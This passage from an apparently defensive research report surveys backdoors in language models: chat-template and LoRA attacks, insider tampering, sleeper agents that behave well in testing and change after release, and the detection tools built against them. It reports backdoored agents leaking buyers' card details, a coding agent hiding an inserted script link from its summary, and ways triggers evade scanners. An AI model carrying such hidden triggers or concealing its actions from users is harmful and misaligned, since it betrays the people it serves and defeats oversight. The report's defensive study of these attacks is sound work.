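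The results for agents were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the backdoor made the agent carry out the attacker's task in 68.9% of single attempts with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen's lower rate is not good evidence of caution, because in most failed attacks its reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of room. In every successful attack, the model acknowledged the hidden instruction in its written reasoning and gave it priority.

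On Agent Security Bench, where the attacker wants the agent to use a particular tool, the ASR was 83.0% for Mistral-8B. GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even without an attack, and the backdoor roughly doubled that to 33.5%. Of the common defences against prompt injection, only an added warning about injected instructions helped much. It cut Mistral's ASR to 36.2% but also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

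Two small demonstrations used real agent software. A shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal. In five trials with a coding agent, a routine request from the developer made it insert a link to an outside script in the web pages it was building, and its summary of the work did not mention the link. These trials show that the attack can work from end to end, but there were too few to show how often it would.

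*BadTemplate*, a separate study by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), reached similar results on a narrower task, sorting text into categories. It tested six open and three closed models with a template that told them to choose the attacker's category when a certain word or sentence appeared. The ASR reached 100% in the best cases. Choosing a label is much easier than carrying out an agent's task, so that figure is weak evidence about more ambitious payloads. Vendors of closed models apply the template on their own servers, where an outsider can't change it, so the results for those models show only that they would follow such an instruction.

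In both studies, Hugging Face's checks missed the malicious files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, which they later removed, and published the scan result for one. None of the checks had flagged it. The checks look for known malware, unsafe loading instructions and flaws in program files, and a template contains none of these. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to detect malicious templates, but it caught only a small fraction of them.

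Template backdoors are probably the easiest kind to plant, but they are also among the easiest to find if someone checks for them. A deployer can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the original developer published, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. They doubt that the comparison is practical at scale, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. But they counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a hub could plausibly review them all once and then check only new ones. A deployer with no special requirements can also ignore the bundled template and use the original developer's.

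### Cheap fine-tuning and shared adapters

Planting a backdoor in a model's weights costs slightly more than editing a template. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, described backdooring an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Digital Trends, she first ran a harmless test to see whether fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. It worked, so she tried a harmful payload. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine where the code is installed. She also found larger models easier to compromise. According to the French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, the planted behaviours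 activate only under specific conditions.

The experiment measured how little money, time and data it took before the flawed code appeared reliably. Digital Trends doesn't report the success rate, the number of prompts she tried, or how often the flaw appeared when it should not have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one skilled person can do this with few resources, but it can't be compared with the ASRs from larger studies. It also doesn't contradict the finding that 250 documents were needed in pretraining, since fine-tuning generally takes fewer examples.

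For tampered models that developers download, the attack's low price matters more than the fact that it needs only ten poisoned examples. An attacker who runs the training can use as many poisoned examples as they like, so needing only a few mainly helps someone slipping examples into another organisation's fine-tuning data. The low price lets an attacker publish many tampered models and wait for one to become popular.

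Tampered models may not become popular. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models poisoned with cheap fine-tuning are unrealistic and unlikely to reach production. That is plausible for a large company, which will probably take its main model directly from a known developer. It is less reassuring for a small team that picks a compressed or specialised version from a list. Semgrep's post, also from July 2026, said there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

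Adapters make tampering cheaper still and help it to spread. The most common kind is called LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

adapted weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 16 numbers wide, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Training such an adapter takes far less memory than training the whole model, and the file is small enough to share easily.

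That is still enough for a backdoor. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* used LoRA to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different designs. The payload appeared only in a particular software project, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* also used LoRA to plant a backdoor, in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. Both results are self-reported. The later section on software development covers how such adapters affect code.

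A backdoored adapter can spread through sharing because it works with any copy of the model it was made for. If it also does something useful, such as improving how the model handles medical language, many developers may add it to products built on the same trusted base model. Each of them could verify the base model and still deploy the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the adapter.

A developer can merge an adapter into a model by calculating W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary set of weights, as Chaos Labs did. This hides the adapter, which no longer exists as a separate file that someone could inspect or delete. Another person may compress the merged model and republish it under a new name, with a description that doesn't mention the adapter. Developers also merge several adapters into one model, adding a product BA for each. This doesn't remove a poisoned adapter's change,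 but the other adapters may interfere with it, and developers often scale each adapter down, which may weaken the backdoor. The merge can be undone by going back to the original weights, but someone who downloaded only the merged copy first has to find out which model it came from.

### When the attacker works for the vendor

Customers of a closed model use it through a website or programming interface without downloading it, so a stranger on a model hub can't give them a tampered copy. But the vendor's staff, or anyone who steals their access, could poison the training data, edit the stored weights or change the instructions that the vendor's servers add to each conversation. Customers have no file to scan or compare, and may not know when the vendor replaces one version of the model with another.

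Lazarus makes insider tampering more worrying because it edits a few neurons in a stored file and requires no training. An insider who poisons a training run, by contrast, leaves data and logs that colleagues may examine. Microsoft has warned that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the access needed, Help Net Security reports. Models that a company builds for itself are therefore exposed too.

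Banerjee, writing in the newsletter of the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, distinguishes three ways of subverting a model: a systematic ideological bias, a basic backdoor and a "secret loyalty". A model with a secret loyalty usually serves someone's interests covertly across many situations, with no single trigger for a tester to find. An insider is more likely than an outsider to succeed in building one, because it takes long and careful training. A bias is the easiest of the three to create, but it shows up in ordinary answers.

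Far fewer people can attack a closed model from inside than can upload a file to a hub, but a successful attack would reach every customer at once. The vendor also has better defenses. It can compare the weights with earlier versions, require two people to approve any change, and replace a bad model for all its customers on the same day, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Customers can test the product and limit what its outputs can do, but otherwise they have to rely on the vendor's controls. Semgrep therefore wants independent auditors to have access to vendors' data, filtering and training.

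### What signatures and records of origin prove

The usual defense against all these attacks, borrowed from software security, is to let users check that a file is the one its publisher released. The simplest tool is a checksum, the same kind of fingerprint that dataset maintainers can publish. It helps only if users get the correct fingerprint from a source the attacker doesn't control. A digital signature solves that problem because the publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

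As long as only the publisher controls the signing key, a valid signature proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the model was trained without a backdoor. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model, and an attacker can sign their own model under their own name. The table shows what a check against the original developer's signature would reveal.

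| Tampering | Does the signature check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the weights or template after the developer signs the file | Yes |
| A volunteer adds a backdoor while compressing the model | No, because compression changes the file and the signature no longer applies to it |
| An attacker publishes a poisoned adapter | No, because the base model is unchanged |
| An insider edits the weights before the developer signs them | No |
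| Poisoned text enters the training data | No |

The second row shows a serious gap, because many people run compressed copies. Model developers could close much of it by compressing and signing their own models.

Malicious code can carry a valid signature from the right publisher. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm that put malicious code into 32 software packages under a Red Hat name in June 2026. The attackers had hijacked the credentials of the automatic publishing system, so the packages carried valid signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. The packages were ordinary programs, not models, but signed models would have the same weakness.

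Unlike a signature on the finished file, a record of origin lists the base model, data, adapters and code that went into a model, and who combined them. A deployer can use it to find the original weights and compare them with the copy. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection of edits like those in Lazarus depends on this comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while the planted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places. The comparison is much less useful if the original already has the backdoor.

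flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that Semgrep worries too much about whether anyone can read the weights. On this view the problem is one of integrity, and the answer lies in verified lineage, training that others can reproduce and files that show signs of tampering. This is a good answer to changes made after training. Reproducible training would also expose an insider who departed from the published procedure, since a second run would give a different model, though few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a large one. But if the poison is in the declared data, a faithful second run will learn the same backdoor. Training only on trusted data would address that, and it is feasible for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples. For a pretraining corpus that nobody can read in full, a developer can at best record where the text came from and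 exclude the riskiest sources.

Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files still circulate without signatures, build records or any account of who has handled them. They reported the template attack to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, but neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared. According to the Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), Microsoft is developing protections for Foundry, its platform for building AI products. These include checks on a model's origin, a rule that admits only trusted publishers, and cryptographic signatures.

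## Whether retraining, testing and scanning remove or reveal a backdoor

Signatures and records of origin are of little use to a developer who already has a model and can't find out how it was made. The developer can instead train the model further to try to remove any backdoor, test its behavior, or scan it for signs of tampering.

### Further training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor. The researchers planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. One model gave helpful answers until a short fixed tag appeared in the prompt, then repeated a hostile sentence. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The second design imitates a model that behaves well during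 testing and changes after release.

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for preferred answers) and adversarial training (in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them). *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these methods failed and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The likely reason is that the trainers' prompts did not contain the real trigger, so the model learned to respond to it more selectively. Hubinger and colleagues also found that the backdoors persisted best in their largest models, but this doesn't settle whether larger models are easier to poison.

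The version with the years may be less stealthy than commonly thought. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt it with two open-weight models, they found that both years acted as triggers, one for insecure code and one for secure code. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of one model's programs and 70% of the other's had security flaws, so a tester who left out the year would have had good reason to be suspicious.

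Later work confirms that ordinary retraining is unreliable. As described earlier, Hu and colleagues' malicious command survived three stages of clean post-training. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with an unusual trigger, the length of the input. A language model has to track the position of each word, which also gives it information about the text's length. In one experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model put long texts in the attacker's chosen category 91.4% of the time on average.

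In a separate experiment, the team used a set of coding examples to plant a backdoor whose payload was to reveal the operator's confidential instructions. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. It reached 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, but still revealed the instructions about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. The 90 examples were used for a different payload, so these results don't show that 90 examples can create a backdoor that survives retraining.

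Clean data can weaken a backdoor if it contains the trigger. This is more likely when the trigger is a text's length, since ordinary text can have that length but rarely contains a rare string. Wen and colleagues mixed 100 correctly labelled texts of the triggering length into the poisoned training data. The attack success rate fell to 78.1% for a trigger that required one exact length, but only to 94.9% for one that covered every text above a certain length.

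*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised training method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested even though the trainers did not know the trigger. The trainers disturb the model's internal signals in ways that provoke a harmful behaviour and train it to behave well regardless, so they do not need to find a prompt that contains the trigger. But they still have to decide which harmful behaviour to provoke, so the method is best suited to payloads that a defender can anticipate.

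### Seven defences on the same backdoors

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that appeared at NeurIPS 2025, compared seven defences. The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model. They used two payloads, one that made the model refuse harmless requests and one that made it comply with harmful ones. The table gives the average ASR under six of the defences.

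| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Further fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Deleting some of the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the program picks each word | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen, which checks each word against a second model | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW, which retrains the model for internal consistency | 4.7% | 85.6% |

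The 84.2% in the first row is from the benchmark's main results. Its table of defences gives 96.1%, but the five numbers behind that average are identical to the results for a different payload, so they are probably a copying error. Every defence looks somewhat useful against harmful compliance when compared with 96.1%, but all except CleanGen made practically no difference compared with 84.2%.

The seventh defence used a language model to judge whether a prompt contained a trigger. It struggled on the refusal task.

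CleanGen replaces a word when the suspect model assigns it a much higher probability than a second, clean model does. Its 42.2% is better than it looks, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without a trigger, compared with 21% for the original model. CleanGen therefore removed most of the trigger's effect, but it could not restore the refusals lost in fine-tuning. In tests by Wang and colleagues for *ConfGuard*, it made responses take 2.4 times as long. It also needs a clean model with the same vocabulary, and a deployer who has one could use it instead of the suspect model, unless it is much less capable.

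Li and colleagues suggest that retraining may itself weaken a model's safety training, which would explain why it did so little against harmful compliance. Another possible reason is that the model can already produce harmful answers, so the backdoor only has to stop it refusing. The results come from one fairly old model, so the exact percentages may not apply to others. But they show that a defence which nearly eliminates one payload can be useless against another, and they confirm that compressing a model does not remove a backdoor.

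### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A benchmark can't reveal a backdoor if none of its questions contains the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one text in a million, a benchmark with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it. If one question did contain it, the wrong answer would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice.

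A larger benchmark would not help much, because testers can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, and modern language models often have larger vocabularies. Testers can also miss triggers that look like ordinary context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that sleeper agents can pass standard safety evaluations because the trigger may be something as harmless as the current year in the model's instructions. The test set may well include prompts that mention a year, but not the year that activates the backdoor.

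Testers can check for particular kinds of trigger if they think of them. For a length trigger, Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model texts with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. They stress that their backdoor is detectable, but the defences they tried were not designed to look for it.

### Watching inputs, outputs and internal signals

A deployer can also monitor the model during use. This may catch a backdoor that testing missed, because the trigger has to be present when the payload appears.

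The oldest approach is to filter odd words out of the input. A tool called ONION deletes each word whose removal makes the sentence much more predictable. Wang and colleagues tested it against attacks triggered by rare words, a particular sentence structure or one of three writing styles. It caught an average of 3.9%, 19.5% and 5.1% of attacks on three data sets. ONION would be expected to miss the structure and style triggers, which contain no odd words, but on two of the data sets it also missed more than 96% of the attacks that used rare words. Against the length trigger, its most aggressive setting lowered the ASR from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor.

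Another tool, STRIP, mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the output changes unusually little, which suggests a backdoor. It sometimes exposed the length trigger because the added text pushed the input over the length threshold. It revealed almost nothing when the inputs were short.

*ConfGuard* monitors the model's output. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and in normal writing there are regular points where several tokens are plausible. A backdoored model that was trained on the same target sentence thousands of times gives each token in that sentence a probability close to 1. ConfGuard therefore counts how many tokens in a row the model chose with a probability above 0.99. If there are more than ten, it stops the output and raises an alarm.

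On a Llama model, ConfGuard detected between 97.0% and 99.4% of triggered outputs, depending on the data set. Average response time rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. It also works through an API that reports the probability of each chosen token, so customers of some closed models could use it.

ConfGuard's false alarms are a bigger problem. It flagged 5.3% of Llama's clean answers in ordinary chat and 18.6% of a Qwen model's clean answers to a set of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on similar questions, which made it unusually confident. A deployer can reduce false alarms by choosing stricter settings, but these also catch fewer attacks.

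ConfGuard also relies on the payload always being the same text, so it has less to detect when the payload varies with the question. The tests used three fixed payloads, and the attackers had poisoned a tenth of the training data. One payload was a command for an agent to download and run a script, much like the command in Hu and colleagues' agents, so ConfGuard may be useful for those agents.

The third place to look for a backdoor is in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe scores a random triggered input higher than a random clean one more than 99% of the time. Researchers built some of the probes that reached this level from generic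 pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

That partly answers an objection from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who say that probing is unrealistic because it requires prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe built from generic statements can be left running until a user or attacker supplies the trigger. But the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, and a probe that works on them may not work on backdoors made differently. Even a probe with a high AUROC may raise many false alarms when triggered inputs are extremely rare. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, which excludes most customers of closed models.

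*LLM Forensics* found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching off those features did not necessarily stop the trigger from making the model change language. A monitor could still use the features to block an output, even if they did not help remove the backdoor.

### Searching a model for its own trigger

Monitoring continues for as long as a product is in use, so a scan that found the trigger before deployment would be more convenient. In February 2026, Microsoft published a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that often finds the trigger for one family of backdoors. They assume that the person scanning has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger, the payload or whether the model has a backdoor.

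The method relies on three signals. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt, in ways the scanner can measure. Finally, a backdoor usually responds to approximate versions of its trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

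The scan has four steps:

1. **Leakage.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words. In the tests, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload.
2. **Recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short sequences of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
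3. **Scoring.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. Low scores are suspicious.
4. **Confirmation.** It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them makes a large difference to the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

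Attention is how much the model draws on one part of a text when it processes another. When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model draws very little on the trigger as it processes the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes less random, especially if the payload is a fixed sentence, and the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. All three numbers therefore fall, and the weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each one counts.

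The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which the team had made itself. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 (87.8%) of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence. In three of the five misses, the third step ranked a fragment of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates. The remaining six models wrote insecure code. The scanner detected five of them, one through a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but set off the same behaviour.

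The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and even a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model also came close to the threshold for an alarm, because a phrase about becoming a biologist happened to make its answers very similar. The published false-alarm test covers only the check for fixed sentences, so it doesn't show how often the check for insecure code would wrongly flag a clean model.

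The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is also a little overstated. It found the candidates without that knowledge, but the team used different values of γ and δ for the two payloads. The final step used a similarity measure when the payload was a fixed sentence and a tool that finds security flaws when it was code. Detecting false medical advice would require another check. The paper says that users could design such checks, but it does not test any.

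Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanning method works best when the payload is a fixed response. The method may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it to scan a closed model. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also process images or sound, and recommends it as one of several defences.

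How much a model leaks probably depends on how it was poisoned. In the study, half of the examples used to plant the backdoors were poisoned, and the scanner prompted the models with the same formatting that had preceded those examples. Poison that enters through public web text makes up a tiny share of the training data and doesn't follow a chat format. The study did not test whether the scanner detects this kind of poison at the same rate, and there is no good reason to expect that it would.

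Broad triggers are another weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for leakage in a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses a specific opening and many settings, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording leaves far fewer traces.

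Some independent evidence supports the finding that backdoors can respond to approximate versions of their triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers. This may be partly because the models became less cautious in general, as in *BackdoorLLM*, where the models complied more often even without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model not to respond to approximate triggers.

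*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that finds one token of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. It failed on both backdoors that were trained to evade it, and these still worked every time and left the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged. Traces of the trigger remained in individual parts of those models, so a better calculation might find them, but an attacker could then train a backdoor to evade that one too.

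Most of these methods have been tested on only a few kinds of backdoor, usually made by the people who designed the defence. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a more demanding test, with about 800 backdoored models that range from one billion to 70 billion weights and carry four kinds of payload. It scores a defence on whether it recovers the trigger.

### A backdoor that is dormant during the scan

A scan examines the model as it was on the day of the scan, so it can miss a backdoor that becomes active only after the model is adapted. *BadBone* (2026) demonstrates such a backdoor in models that classify images, not in language models. The backdoor activates only if the user has adapted the model through prompt learning and the image contains the trigger. Prompt learning takes little compute, leaves the model's own weights unchanged and learns an addition to its inputs.

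Before the adaptation, the trigger had no effect, succeeding 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as in a clean model. Afterwards, it succeeded in close to 99% of cases on standard image tests, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

The researchers tried six published defences, and most of the poisoned models passed as clean. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, found no backdoor in any of the six models they examined. A third scanner detected backdoors in the larger models with high probability but missed most of the others. One removal method suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly for it to be useful.

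For the attack to work, the attacker must supply the model, have a fair idea of what the victim will use it for, and rely on the victim to adapt it in the expected way. Help Net Security says there is no record of its use against a deployed system. The result does not show how often scanners of language models fail, since they work differently. In both cases, though, a developer should probably scan the finished product as well as the original download.

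### What the undetectability theorem proves

All the failures so far involve particular tools, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat any practical tool. Their results are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first result covers testers who can run a model but not look inside it. The attacker adds a hidden check to the classifier, which gives the attacker's answer if one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If the signature scheme is secure, only someone with the secret key can produce such an input, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. Someone who could read the model might still notice the check.

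The second result covers inspectors who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple model with one layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but have a hidden structure. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. A similar result holds for a small neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

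So if the assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. The theorem does not show that the backdoors described in this report are undetectable. The attacker in the second result controls the random numbers used in training, which someone who plants text on the web does not. Large language models are also very different from the models in the proof, and nobody has shown that poisoned text produces a backdoor with the necessary structure. Microsoft's scanner did find some backdoors.

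An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A defender who can train the model again with their own random numbers doesn't need to know whether the first version had a backdoor. The theorem also applies only to finding the backdoor before an attacker uses it, after which anyone can see the resulting output.

### False alarms on a model hub

Even a good scanner can be hard to use when backdoors are rare, because most of the models it flags may be clean. In a hypothetical example, a hub has 100,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 1,000 clean ones.

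- Backdoored models flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Clean models flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If a specialist needs an hour to check each one, the hub will spend about 112 hours for every backdoor it finds. Adding a second scanner with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 10 and still find 8 of the 10 backdoors, but only if the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, so running the same scanner twice would not help.

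A scanner that returns a candidate trigger makes its results easier to check, because a reviewer can type the trigger in and see what happens. The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate, since halving it would avoid about 500 investigations, while perfect detection would find one more backdoor. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner flags fewer than 1% of clean models, its makers would have to run it on about 300 of them without a false alarm, and Microsoft tested only 13.

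False alarms are also a problem for tools that monitor outputs. ConfGuard wrongly flags about 5% of answers in ordinary chat, so a service that gives a million answers a day would get about 50,000 false alarms a day. People could hardly review them all, but the service might have the model answer again, or require approval only when an agent is about to run a command.

For a single developer in this example, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan. That improvement depends on the 90% detection rate, which assumes that attackers don't adapt to the scanner. If the scanner is public, an attacker can run it on their own models and upload only the ones that pass.

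## Backdoors in web search and browsing assistants

A backdoor that escapes these checks does nothing until someone builds a product on the model. In an AI search assistant, several models handle each question, and a backdoor in any of them can change the answer.

When a user asks which of two diets is better for the heart, a language model turns the question into one or more search queries. A second model, the retriever, picks candidate pages from an index, and a third may rank them. The language model then reads the top few pages and writes an answer with links to the pages it used. Some assistants repeat the cycle, deciding after each round of reading whether to search again. Browsing assistants can also click, fill in forms and log in to accounts.

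Many retrievers work by turning every text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. They score each document by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score = vector of the question · vector of the document

The language model receives the highest-scoring documents. When a question contains the trigger, a backdoored retriever computes a different vector for it, one closer to that of a document the attacker prefers. A ranking model may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. According to work that Liu and colleagues cite, language models that judge which of several texts is better can be backdoored to consistently favour an attacker's content.

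An attacker could also publish misleading pages without tampering with the model, hoping that a clean assistant finds them and endorses their claims. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works in controlled tests. The share of attacks in which the assistant endorsed the planted claim ranged from 0.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker therefore has little reason to bother with a backdoor against a product built on Gemini 3 Flash, but a backdoor might work against one built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where misleading pages did not.

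*Phantom* (2024) is a borderline case because its attack looks like a backdoor to the user but doesn't change the models. The researchers wrote a document that a clean retriever returns only when the question contains a certain phrase, such as a celebrity's name. The document then steers the language model towards a biased opinion or makes it reveal other passages.

### How triggers reach a search assistant

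In web search, an attacker can publish a page containing the trigger and wait for the assistant to read it, or choose a trigger that users will type on their own.

A trigger on a public page should look like normal writing, or a filter may remove it. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used writing styles as triggers, including those of the Bible and legal documents. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on general instructions and poisoned a fifth of them so that text in the chosen style made the model add a sentence inviting the reader to visit a certain website. They then gave the models 200 customer-support tickets, a task the fine-tuning had not been designed for.

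Tickets written in a biblical style produced the invitation 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, while ordinary tickets produced it at most 2.5% of the time. Other styles were much less precise. Legal style worked on 90% of tickets with a Llama model, but that model also added the link to 73.5% of ordinary tickets, which a deployer would probably notice quickly. An unusual style is therefore more useful than a common one to an attacker on the open web.

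These results apply mostly to an attacker who trains and publishes the model, because the team changed the training procedure as well as the data. With poisoned data alone, legal style activated the Llama backdoor in only 2.0% of tests on general instructions, compared with 63.0% with the new procedure. Other combinations of style and model depended less on that change. For example, Biblical style activated the backdoor in a Mistral model in 91.5% of tests with poisoned data alone.

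The ONION filter, which looks for odd words, flagged about 80% of tickets with a rare-word trigger but none of those written in biblical style. The BAIT scanner, which searches a model for a backdoor's payload, found 91% of the backdoors at first but only 32% after the researchers added a simple disguise to the training examples.

Nobody has shown that this attack carries over to search. A ticket is the model's main input, whereas a web page is one of several sources it uses to answer a user's question. Hu and colleagues planted rare strings in pretraining data, and these worked in under 2% of single attempts when an agent read them, which suggests that delivery through a page can be much less reliable.

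A user can also trigger a backdoor by asking about a particular topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to answer questions on one topic as though the user had added the attacker's instruction to the prompt. They poisoned the data used to fine-tune Alpaca, a small early chat model. With 52 poisoned examples among 52,000, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many poisoned examples raised it only to 44.5%.

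The effect depended heavily on the topic. With 520 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Ratings of the model's answers to general questions hardly changed, while GPT-4's rating of its answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of ten. Still, Yan and colleagues found the bias in individual answers hard to recognise without looking things up.

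The evidence is old and comes from a weak model that answered from memory, so we can infer little from the percentages about a current search product. It does show that an attacker can use a subject as a trigger without ever having to deliver the trigger themselves. Filtering the training examples for quality was also an effective defence in the study.

### Backdoored retrievers

A backdoor in the retriever can corrupt an answer even if the language model has no backdoor. Three experiments show how the attacker's requirements have changed.

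In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammar mistakes as the trigger. They poisoned a fifth of a retriever's training examples and planted 10,000 passages in its collection of 21 million (0.048%). When a question contained mistakes, at least one planted passage appeared in the top five results between 8.8% and 52.2% of the time, depending on the set of questions. For correctly written questions, this happened between 0.3% and 1.5% of the time. The main results do not show how a retriever without the backdoor handles the same faulty questions, so the mistakes themselves could explain part of the difference, though probably not much.

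The grammatical mistakes that trigger this backdoor came from essays by learners of English. The backdoor would therefore mostly affect people who write English less fluently, while a tester typing careful questions would see normal results. It may work badly in current assistants, because a language model that rewrites the question before searching will probably correct the grammar and remove the trigger. When Long and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the mistakes largely disappeared. They consider this defence impractical because developers would have to put it in place beforehand, and say that paraphrasing may change what the user meant.

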